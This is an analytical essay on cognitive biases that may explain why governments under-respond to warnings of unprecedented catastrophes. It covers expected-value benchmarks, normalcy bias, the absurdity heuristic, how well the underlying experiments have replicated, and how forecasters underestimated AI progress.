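# Cognitive biases in how institutions respond to unprecedented catastrophic risks

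## Deciding whether a response to a warning is too small

Governments regularly receive warnings about unprecedented catastrophic risks, which are possible disasters of very large scale that have never happened, such as a pandemic worse than any on record or the extinction of humanity by a new technology. They often do little in response. One common explanation is cognitive bias, a systematic error that arises from the mental shortcuts people use to make quick judgements. But there are no past instances from which to estimate how often these disasters occur, so outside observers may be unable to tell whether an official who does nothing is making a mistake.

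In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could power nuclear weapons. His colleague Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating. A government minister could dismiss a warning for the same reason. The bombs of 1945 proved Szilard right about the physics, but they don't show whether Fermi reasoned badly from what he knew at the time, and people who know the outcome are poor judges of that. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), based on a real lawsuit, about a city that had decided not to hire a watcher for its drawbridge. The experimenters told subjects that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent. Of those who had only the facts the city had,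 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57 per cent called the city negligent. The figure was 56 per cent when subjects were explicitly told to avoid hindsight.

Four explanations for official inaction are common. Normalcy bias is underestimating a threat because one expects events to continue as before. The absurdity heuristic is judging a claim unlikely because it sounds strange, without examining the evidence for it. Scope insensitivity is valuing the prevention of a harm about the same no matter how many people it would affect. A short electoral horizon gives elected officials an incentive to favour policies whose results voters will see before the next election.

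Unlike the other explanations, the electoral horizon requires no error of judgement. A minister can believe a warning completely and still expect, correctly, that voters will resent the cost of prevention and never notice the disaster it prevented. Nassim Taleb, whom Yudkowsky quotes on this point, called prevention "a silent and thankless activity". Better evidence may correct a misjudgement, but it will not move a minister who already agrees with it, and who may respond to rewards instead. Rewards do little to correct a misjudgement. Yudkowsky reports that paying subjects for good answers often fails to remove a bias, even when the sums were worth months of salary. In practice, incentives can also cause errors, because people hold a conclusion they dislike to a higher standard. They ask whether the evidence compels them to accept it, but they ask only whether the evidence allows them to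 accept a conclusion they like.

### The benchmark

Calling a response too small implies some size that it ought to have had. The benchmark response is the effort that the stated probability, loss and cost of prevention would justify. In its simplest form the rule is to act when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* the share of that risk which the proposed measure would remove, *L* the loss if the disaster happens and *C* the cost of the measure.

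If a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, faces a 1 per cent risk of a disaster that would kill everyone in it, a programme that cuts the risk to 0.9 per cent would save 340,000 lives in expectation (0.001 × 340 million). US federal departments have in recent years valued preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, the programme is worth about $4.4 trillion, so a government that refuses to spend $10 billion on it gives up benefits worth more than 400 times the cost.

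If the disaster were a thousand times less likely, at 1 in 100,000, the same programme would save 340 lives in expectation, worth $4.4 billion, and the government would be right to refuse the $10 billion. The official may behave the same way in both cases. The programme breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 44,000, so the refusal was an error only if the evidence at the time put the probability higher than that.

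People are also least reliable when estimating that number. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked subjects which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give on being right. When subjects gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 per cent of the time. Experts can do badly too. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known engineers for a range with an even chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make its foundation fail, and none of the seven ranges contained it. An official's offhand estimate of "one in a million" therefore doesn't show that a risk is below 1 in 44,000.

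Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that an expert's estimate of a million to one, without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model behind it, is probably worth something like 20 to 1, though he calls the conversion inexact. As a rule for catastrophe warnings, this seems to put the probability much too high. In a quiz with two possible answers, one is always true, but most of the disasters people can imagine will never happen. If a hundred far-fetched warnings each deserved odds of 1 in 20, about five of the disasters should happen. It is more defensible to apply the benchmark across the whole range of probabilities that informed people hold, which for extinction caused by AI spans orders of magnitude. If action is worthwhile at both ends of the range, disagreement about the probability doesn't justify inaction. If action is worthwhile only at the higher estimates, the official may simply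 have accepted the lower ones, and that doubt can be reasonable.

The formula also omits harms that come from acting, unless someone deliberately adds them to *C*. By stopping small floods, levees encourage people to drop their guard, which can raise the average yearly damage. Yudkowsky worries that if a political rule shut down research projects at the mere suggestion of a risk to human existence, scientists would never make the suggestion. Agencies also incur costs when they act on false alarms, warnings that no disaster would have followed even if everyone had ignored them. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold, and engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals. But Yudkowsky points out that preventing the accident would have meant attending to every warning that looked as serious at the time. The benchmark can account for this if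 *p* is the share of such warnings that come true. People judging in hindsight treat *p* as 1. Suppose it is actually one in fifty, and that heeding a warning always works. The agency must then incur *C* fifty times for each shuttle it saves, which may still be worthwhile.

Waiting for evidence has value because the evidence may change the decision. Suppose the earlier figure of 1 in 100,000 reflects uncertainty: there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real and the risk is 1 in 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance that there is no danger. The $10 billion programme would still not be worth buying today. But if a study could settle the matter before the danger arrived, there would be a 1 per cent chance of learning that the programme was worth $442 billion, a gain of $432 billion after its cost. The study is therefore worth up to about $4.3 billion, and a government that rightly refuses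 the programme can still be badly wrong to refuse the study. Fermi's reply to Szilard is especially open to this criticism, because he dismissed the idea of looking into the danger.

### From a warning to a programme

A single official seldom decides the whole response. Someone in the institution must hear the warning, someone must believe it, ministers and their advisers must rank it against other claims, a treasury or legislature must fund the response, and an agency must carry it out. If a sound warning has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each of these five stages, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving all of them. At 80 per cent a stage, the figure is 33 per cent, so an institution can lose two sound warnings in three without anyone in it being badly biased. Its head may not notice, because people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed.

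What officials hear depends partly on what others report. Combs and Slovic (1979) counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors about the frequency of causes of death closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. An unprecedented disaster has no past deaths for newspapers to report, though a vivid enough story can make up for that.

People judge a warning partly by how others around them react. Latané and Darley (1969) let smoke seep into a waiting room where subjects were sitting. Of subjects who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. If three people acted independently at that rate, at least one would report the smoke about 98 per cent of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38 per cent of the time. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the real subject reported it in only 10 per cent of cases. Each person looks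 to the others for a sign of alarm, sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Officials in a ministry are in a very different situation, because they have duties and months to think. But the same line of research found that subjects who believed a victim depended on them in particular were much more likely to help, which is a reason to give one named office the job of responding to a warning.

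At the ranking stage, errors can inflate a response as well as shrink it. Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked business students bound for Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways and $7.44 for the entire trip. They offered more for narrower cover, even though the broader cover included it. The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly criticized the US government for guarding particular targets against movie-style plots while neglecting emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

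Electoral incentives can affect funding more than any other part of a response, because the cost falls in this year's budget. Requiring a written estimate of lives saved can help, because the treasury then has to multiply by the number of people at risk, however its officials feel about that number. Even a funded programme may arrive late. Buehler and colleagues (1994) asked psychology students when they expected to hand in their theses, and when they would do so if everything went as badly as possible. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had expected and seven more than their worst case.

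Averaging many judgements cancels errors that are independent of one another. If twenty advisers misjudge a probability in different directions, their average will usually be more accurate than most of their individual estimates. But averaging does not reduce an error they all share, such as underestimating a risk because nothing like it has ever happened. Shared error is the greater worry with unprecedented risks, because every adviser has lived through the same uneventful history. A small response therefore does not prove that any particular official was biased. To find the cause, an investigator has to identify the stage at which the warning stopped and examine what the people there knew and wrote.

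### Yudkowsky's chapter and its caution

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, wrote the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that supplies most of the experiments described so far. He argues that people judge threats to humanity with the same minds they use for quiz questions and travel insurance, and that higher stakes do not improve their judgement. He therefore takes the known biases one at a time and asks how each would distort a judgement about human extinction. People judge how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody remembers an extinction. They let a general liking for a technology lower their estimate of its dangers. They also overestimate how likely a detailed scenario is and underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible disasters will happen. This second error affects estimates of extinction risk because extinction could come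 from any of many disasters.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that none of the experiments was about extinction, and that no experimental literature on the psychology of such risks yet existed. He also observes that talk of the end of the world seems to put people in the frame of mind they use for myths and films, but he labels this anecdotal. The chapter is therefore best read as a list of biases that might be at work, since it cannot establish that any of them caused a particular response.

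People who give warnings may also be biased. When a warning is told as a detailed story, each added detail makes it sound more plausible but less probable. Journalists who illustrate articles on AI with the *Terminator* films are treating fiction as a precedent. Yudkowsky includes himself in this criticism. He once put a 90 per cent chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and came to regard the figure as "complete gibberish". Reassurances have the same problem. If an official says that a danger is under control because of five separate safeguards, all of which must hold, each safeguard on the list makes the claim sound more plausible but less probable.

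Taber and Lodge (2000) showed students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and a balanced set of arguments pushed the two sides further apart. Both effects were strongest among the students who knew most about politics. Likewise, someone who learns about biases but looks for them only in opponents has gained a new way to reject unwelcome evidence, and Yudkowsky tells his readers that he may have harmed them by teaching them about biases. His rule is to settle the facts before turning to psychology: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" For example, estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy, not why people enjoy or dislike disaster stories.

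Once a benchmark shows that a response was too small, diagnosing the bias behind it helps in choosing a remedy. A country whose ministers disbelieve a sound warning needs a different remedy from one whose ministers believe it but are delaying action until after the election. The benchmark should still come first, because a critic who starts from the psychology will find a bias in every official who disagrees, and an official who knows the same psychology can do the same to every critic.

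### Which of the findings have replicated

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that experimenters had tested the obvious objections and found the results robust. Psychologists have since repeated many published experiments with larger samples, and his claim now looks too broad. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and got a significant result in the original direction for 49 per cent of them. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. The papers cover fields from economics to education, and all of them were published after Yudkowsky's chapter.

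Findings about judgement itself have replicated slightly more often. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision-making replicated, or 57 per cent. Researchers who bet on the results had expected 70 per cent. An earlier tally, *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019), counted 23 clear successes among 39 completed attempts. Even when a replication finds an effect in the same direction, the effect tends to be smaller. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 findings on more than 15,000 people, and the median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations to 0.15.

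The chapter's experiments have a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, part of an online atlas of replication attempts, lists one successful replication and no failures for the tendency to judge frequency by ease of recall. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the link between liking a technology and discounting its risks, and largely replicated the result.

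The evidence for hindsight bias is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 people and a fairly large effect, and two failed ones. The benchmark does not depend on the size of the bias, because judging officials only on what they knew is sound practice either way.

People's preference for detailed stories depends on the story. The best-known demonstration uses a description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people about 100 women like her. One group estimated on average that 10 would be bank tellers, and another that 19 would be both bank tellers and feminists, which is impossible if only 10 are bank tellers. The error did not appear with a second character,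 a bohemian named James, although Yudkowsky had written that the fallacy survived every test meant to disprove it.

A 1997 study found that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000, as if a life counted for less in a larger group. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the study's experiments with 4,799 people in all. One result replicated in both attempts, but the other reversed in all three. Whether people will pay more to save more lives is a separate question with its own experiments, but these results show how much can depend on how the experimenter presents the choice.

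One can reasonably hypothesize that an official had a bias described in this literature, though some of these hypotheses are better than others. We can judge how far the bias moved a real decision only from the official's own record, because the laboratory figures don't measure it.

### The order of the diagnosis

Diagnosing a particular case starts with the benchmark, using the information officials had at the time and the full range of serious estimates. If the response was adequate across that range, there is no error to explain. If it fell short, the next step is to find the stage where the warning stopped and test each of the four explanations there. A test is useful only if some observation would count against the explanation. For instance, an official with scope insensitivity would hardly change their effort when the number of people at risk changes a great deal, so effort that rises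 in proportion to that number rules out this explanation.

Behaviour that passes a test for a bias may still have another cause. The official may have had sound doubts about the warning, or an interest in the industry concerned. A minister who is privately alarmed may stay silent out of party loyalty, and some officials who appear to ignore a warning never had the power to act on it.

Finally, the tests need checking against past cases whose outcomes are known and whose records are public. Climate warnings between 1965 and 1992 and pandemic planning before Covid-19 are suitable cases. The set should also include false alarms that officials were right to dismiss, because a test that finds bias in those too does not distinguish errors from sound decisions.

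## Testing for normalcy bias

Normalcy bias is hard to distinguish from good sense, because events usually do continue as before. Some of the clearest evidence for it comes from flood plains, where residents know the danger firsthand and researchers can compare the floods residents expect with those that could occur.

### The worst flood in memory

In a study published in 1962, the geographer Robert Kates surveyed homeowners, landlords and business owners in LaFollette, a Tennessee town on the flood plain of Big Creek, and compared the town with five others. The creek had flooded badly in 1950. Most of the people he questioned saw that flood as part of a pattern, so they did not deny that the creek would flood again, but they had trouble imagining a flood much larger than the ones they had known. Yudkowsky quotes Kates's remark that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their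 experience", and his observation that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth their concern.

Even people who had lived through a flood forgot its lessons over time. Travis's *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)* describes business owners who stocked sandbags straight after the flood, later got rid of the sand but saved the bags, and by the time of the interviews were no longer sure where the bags were.

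The same assumption that the worst past event is the worst possible seems to have contributed to deaths in Mississippi in 2005. Hurricane Camille, a storm of the highest wind category, had struck the state in 1969, and people there came to regard it as the worst case. Risk Management Solutions (2007), a firm that models disasters for insurers, reports that Hurricane Katrina drowned 235 people in the state, and that people had stayed in houses outside any official flood zone. Some of them may have been relying on the flood maps rather than on memory, in which case the error would lie with whoever drew the maps.

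Kates had begun by asking why average flood damage in the United States had not fallen 25 years after the Flood Control Act of 1936 set federal engineers to building dams and levees across the country. Better record-keeping and a run of bad floods explained part of this, but people were also investing more in land that flooded. Yudkowsky cites Burton and colleagues (1978) for the point that levees make floods rarer but lead people to take fewer precautions, so each flood does far more damage.

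Suppose a river floods a town every ten years and does $10 million of damage each time, an average of $1 million a year. A levee that stops everything short of a once-a-century flood cuts the average to $100,000, provided the town stays as it is. If people build behind the levee until a flood would cost $150 million, the average rises to $1.5 million.

Building on flood-prone land can still be a sensible choice. The land may be worth the risk, and Kates found that owners were less bothered by a possible loss when they expected the community to help with relief. Going without flood insurance can also have more than one explanation. Yudkowsky reports that people turn it down even at heavily subsidized prices, but in LaFollette, insurance agents never offered it because they did not know on what terms they could get it.

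### Delay at the World Trade Center

Popular accounts of normalcy bias often feature office workers who keep typing while their building burns, and there is some truth in this. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) reports that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, firefighters found people at their desks six hours after the first order to leave.

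The evidence from 11 September 2001 is much better but less striking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the official investigation, telephoned 803 survivors chosen at random from the list of people with entry badges. In the north tower, the first to be struck, the median delay before starting to leave was three minutes for people up to the 76th floor and five minutes for those on floors 77 to 91, just below the impact. Interviewing only survivors might hide the longest delays, but the distortion is probably small for the lower floors, because NIST estimated that only 107 of the tower's roughly 1,500 deaths were below the 92nd floor.

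Averill (2005), in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, reports that before leaving the World Trade Center's north tower, 70 per cent of survivors talked to others, 46 per cent gathered belongings, 30 per cent helped someone and 3 per cent continued working. One person in the last group felt safe and went back to the fax machine. Gershon and colleagues surveyed a non-random sample of 1,444 evacuees from both towers and found that they delayed leaving by six minutes on average and 44 minutes at most. At first, 15 per cent thought the situation was minor and did not consider leaving.

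In the south tower, an announcement at about 9:00 told people to return to their offices, and the second plane hit three minutes later. More than 90 per cent of that tower's survivors had already started to leave. People who heard an announcement had about 1.5 times the odds of a slow start. They were following an instruction, so a search for bias would have to examine the people who gave it and what those people knew at the time.

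Disaster researchers object that "normalcy bias" is a loose label for several different behaviours. People may leave late because they go back for a colleague, wait for orders or think nothing is wrong, and the label doesn't explain any of these behaviours. Averill, Mileti and colleagues, in *Federal Investigation of the Evacuation of the World Trade Center*, accounted for about half of the variation in delay without using the concept. Their predictors were which floor a person was on, whether they met smoke or debris, and whether they stopped to find out more. In the south tower, a sense of danger made people more likely to seek information, which slowed them down. On this evidence, some people left late because they were alarmed, whereas normalcy bias would delay people by making them underestimate the danger.

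The reply is to use "normalcy bias" for only one cause of delay, the expectation that normal conditions will continue. This expectation does seem to have delayed some people. In the survey by Gershon and colleagues, people who judged the situation serious at the outset had nearly four times the odds of starting to evacuate quickly. The two studies used different samples and measures, but together they suggest that disbelief delayed some people and the search for information delayed others. The narrow definition matters when studying a ministry, because delay alone is not evidence of disbelief. An official who orders a study before spending money is seeking information before acting, as the alarmed workers in the south tower did.

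### How quiet experience lowers an estimate

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most people chose words that begin with R, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but words with R in third place are more common. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found a similar error in judgements of danger. People thought accidents killed as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many. People have no examples of an unprecedented disaster to recall, so they will tend to underestimate its likelihood.

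A second line of experiments tests people who learn the odds from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared people who read a description of a gamble with people who learned its odds by sampling the outcomes. Those who read the description tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than stated, while those who sampled tended to choose as if they were less likely. Barron and Erev (2003) had offered repeated choices between a certain loss of 3 and a 1 in 10 chance of losing 32. People chose the gamble 60 per cent of the time, although its average loss was higher, at 3.2 a round. In a later experiment of the same kind, people chose between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first but switched to the gamble within five rounds. By the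 end of the fourth round, about 81 per cent of players would not yet have seen the large loss.

That last figure points to a dispute about the cause. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that the samplers gave too little weight to rare events mostly because they had seldom or never seen one in their few draws, and that a perfect statistician with the same draws might have chosen the same way. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The answer matters less for an official facing a disaster that has never happened, because the official's sample contains no examples of it, however well he or she reasons, and the mistake would be to treat that sample as enough evidence to judge the risk.

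The official learns about the risk of such a disaster from a description, perhaps a percentage in a briefing, and is then reassured by experience as each year passes without one. If the laboratory pattern carries over, the official's concern should be greatest soon after the briefing and then fade, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

Near misses can speed up the fading. A near miss is an event that would have been a disaster but for luck, so a careful observer would treat it as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers instead count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards. Space shuttles had landed safely with damaged seals before Challenger exploded, and each landing could seem to prove that the seals were good enough. But Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss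 Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened. Large US airlines learn from some of their close calls, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*.

False alarms do less harm to readiness than one might expect. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached soon afterwards. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Dow and Cutter (1998) that found no evidence that people had stopped heeding warnings after Bertha.

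The same reliance on examples produces too much concern when an example is fresh. The people who underrated disease in the 1978 study also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. In the towns where people did not expect floods, Kates found that they paid full attention to the danger only during a flood and shortly after it. The reaction can also be too narrow. After the attacks of September 2001, the US aviation authority banned box-cutters, the blades the hijackers had used, from aircraft. Yudkowsky complains that the country learned to stop that attack but not to prepare for other surprises. An institution with normalcy bias may therefore alternate between neglect and alarm.

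### What quiet years rule out

Officials who point to a clean record have some evidence on their side, and it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years without it is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 per cent confidence, the record rules out any rate so high that a run this quiet would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is the value of *p* at which

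(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

Eighty quiet years, roughly the time since the Second World War, therefore rule out only annual risks above about 3.75 per cent (3.7 per cent without the approximation). A risk of that size would mean an almost one in three chance of a disaster within the next ten years. The record is also compatible with no risk at all, so it cannot show that the danger is large, and other evidence is needed to settle the question. If the $10 billion programme considered earlier covered a single year, it would break even at an annual risk of 1 in 44,000, and ruling out a risk of that size would take about 132,000 quiet years.

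Yudkowsky retells Nassim Taleb's story of a trader who went six years without a bad quarter, made nearly $80 million and then lost $300 million in one catastrophe. The trader had made about $3.3 million a quarter, so the strategy lost money on average if such a crash came more often than once in 91 quarters. Twenty-four good quarters were too few to show that crashes were rarer than that. The trader would have needed about 270, or 68 years. The founders of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, who included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, made the same mistake despite having far more statistical training. Their model, built on past prices, gave a negligible probability to the market conditions that ruined the fund in 1998.

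The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. Eighty years of safety before a technology existed provide no evidence about its dangers. If the technology has been in use for four years without a disaster, those years rule out only annual risks above 53 per cent (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so short a record). Even that limit does not hold if the technology becomes more powerful each year, because the earlier years tested a weaker version.

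The record is much more reassuring for natural hazards. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which puts the annual risk of extinction from hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes below about 1 in 100,000. If humans had gone extinct, nobody would be alive to observe it, and philosophers dispute how much that weakens the inference. Even so, officials have a statistical reason to worry less about extinction from a volcano than from a new weapon.

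### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent AI forecasts can be used to test whether people expected too much continuity in a fast-changing field. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one.

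Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but they were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

Todd explains his own errors without invoking normalcy bias. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a defensible way to handle uncertainty, and it looks foolish mainly in hindsight. He also misread the scale. He argues that, on the curve such scores follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Most of the misses also reflect the same burst of progress, so they are not independent. Forecasts that still underestimated progress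 after a year of such misses would be better evidence of bias, but Todd reports that his own improved once he had corrected both errors.

Expecting continuity also worked well for some questions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Some who expected a sharp break were too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, predicted faster progress than 2025 brought. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's creators (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), put the actual pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) used an outside estimate of progress at the AI company Anthropic to calculate that AI's speedup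 of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, which the team had not expected.

These results give officials a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities, but someone can underestimate that progress and still be right about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

### Signs in words and budgets

The plainest sign in a document is a planning limit equal to the worst event on record. A flood defence built to the height of the last great flood is one example, and Britain's pandemic plan, written for influenza and then used for Covid-19, may be another. A second sign is the argument that something has never happened, offered with no mention of how long the record is or whether conditions have changed since it began. (An official who cites failed predictions of doomsday is making a separate argument, about the people who give warnings.)

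Budgets give a sharper test because investigators can sometimes separate the effect of a new risk estimate from the effect of an incident. Suppose a government's scientific advisers raise their estimate of a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 after new research, without any incident, and spending doesn't change. The following year, the budget doubles after a minor incident that leaves the estimate unchanged. Spending is then responding to experience rather than evidence, as normalcy bias predicts. If spending had risen with the new estimate, before any incident, normalcy bias would be a poor explanation for any remaining shortfall. The investigator has to check that the incident gave no new information about the risk, because a first disaster after 80 quiet years is strong evidence about the rate and should change the budget.

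Elected officials might produce the same pattern without normalcy bias, because voters notice incidents and seldom read risk estimates. Researchers can use private papers to tell the two explanations apart. A minister worried about the next election may accept the advisers' figure in a confidential memo and still decline to pay, whereas a minister with normalcy bias will doubt the figure in private as well. The records would look different again if the treasury had no money or the agency lacked the legal power to act.

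The test gives false positives when continuity is the best forecast, because officials who reason soundly also write that a thing has never happened. That argument is good if the record is long compared with the risk in question, the causes have stayed the same, and the disaster would have left a trace in the record. The case against extinction by volcano easily meets the first two conditions, but the case against harm from a four-year-old technology meets neither. Investigators cannot identify the bias by waiting to see whether an official was right. An official who dismisses a 1 per cent annual risk every year will be right in 99 years out of 100 on average, whether the dismissal came from careful study or from never having seen the disaster happen.

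## Testing for dismissal because a warning sounds absurd

Some officials dismiss a warning because it sounds ridiculous, without comparing it with past events. Fermi's "Nuts!" may have been such a reaction. Most claims that sound ridiculous are false, so an official who dismisses one will usually be right. The test therefore has to show whether the official dismissed the warning without looking into evidence that deserved attention.

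### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from blog essays that Yudkowsky published in September 2007. In *Stranger Than History*, he imagined telling someone in 1901 about the future. Some of his statements were true, including one that there is a universal speed limit of exactly 670,616,629.2 miles per hour. He made up others, including that huge spheres would float in the sky and that people would want thieves spanked instead of jailed. The listener could not have identified the true statements by how sensible they sounded.

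Yudkowsky named the heuristic a few days later in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. People judge an event less probable the less it resembles what they expect. He accepted that this usually works, since most objects do not rise when released, but he described three situations in which it fails. People may know a law that explains the exception, such as one that lets them calculate that a helium balloon will rise. They may have good statistics but reject them because the result offends common sense. Or the world may change too much for the present to be a good guide, which he thought was true of most forecasts fifty years ahead. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge over his "absurd" claim that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years, which engineers achieved in 1915.

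Yudkowsky concluded that, over the last few centuries, people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd. His readers objected that he drew his examples from things that did happen. One commented on *Stranger Than History* that "most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly".

A simple scoring rule helps to settle this. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to every prediction that sounds absurd, and another gives each of them 50 per cent, which is what "I don't know" means for a yes-or-no question. Score each forecaster by multiplying together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If a share *f* of the predictions come true, the two forecasters tie when

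0.01^*f* × 0.99^(1 − *f*) = 0.5

which gives an *f* of about 0.15. The dismissive forecaster therefore loses only if more than about 15 per cent of absurd-sounding predictions come true. That seems unlikely for a fair sample of everything people predicted in 1901, so Yudkowsky's conclusion is probably too strong. But the more confident the dismissal, the less room it leaves for error. A forecaster who gives each prediction one chance in a million loses if just over 5 per cent of them come true.

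Another reader pointed out that leading physicists in 1901 might not have found the speed limit crazy, because they already had equations in which moving objects contract. Yudkowsky agreed that specialists often foresee the strangest developments, and took this as a reason to study a subject in depth before judging what is possible. How absurd a warning sounds therefore depends on who hears it. A claim that experts find absurd because it breaks a well-tested law is much more doubtful than one that sounds absurd only to a minister.

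### What experiments can support

Psychologists have hardly studied the absurdity heuristic directly. A good experiment would give officials several warnings with equally strong evidence, some strange and some ordinary, and compare the probabilities they assign to each. Without such experiments, the argument that people use this heuristic relies on research into related biases.

The closest of these is the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how much it resembles a familiar type. Yudkowsky called the absurdity heuristic its mirror image. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for the representativeness heuristic by giving a version of the Linda problem to 211 elected local politicians from larger towns. They described a woman called Vera and asked the politicians to rank three possibilities by likelihood: that she worked for a bank, that she was active in the feminist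 movement, and that she was both. Of the 186 who answered, 72 per cent ranked "both" above at least one of the single descriptions, which is a logical error.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who ranked the three possibilities at random would make the error two times in three. The better evidence is that 30 per cent chose the exact order the stereotype suggests (feminist, then feminist bank employee, then bank employee), compared with the 17 per cent expected from random ranking.

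The other questions gave mixed results. Politicians who estimated the chance of an earthquake in Groningen, a province known for earthquakes, gave higher figures than those who estimated the chance of any natural disaster in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen. The difference was barely statistically significant. They did not make the same error about newspaper headlines, since they thought their town was more likely to make the headlines for any reason than because of a terrorist attack on a public holiday. The researchers also asked half of them about 23 people causing a nuisance in their town and the other half about 53. The two groups rated the problem as equally important and gave it about the same budget, even though, when asked directly, the politicians said the number should affect the budget.

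Politicians therefore seem to judge by resemblance at least some of the time, as other people do, though only about a fifth of those invited took part in the experiment. On the questions where they judged this way, a familiar picture made an event seem more likely. The experiment did not test whether an unfamiliar picture makes an event seem less likely, as the absurdity heuristic requires.

Feelings may also lead people to dismiss a warning. People who like a technology tend to think it less dangerous, and a warning that makes people laugh may likewise seem less serious. Yudkowsky reports anecdotally that people who would never hurt a child sometimes respond to talk of human extinction by saying that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. An official who wrote this in a memo would be expressing a reaction to the idea of extinction, not a view of its probability.

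### Disbelief and fear of ridicule

A minister who doesn't believe a warning may give the same speech as one who believes it but expects to be laughed at for saying so. Research on conformity shows that people easily hide what they think. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, subjects said which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The subjects went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately.

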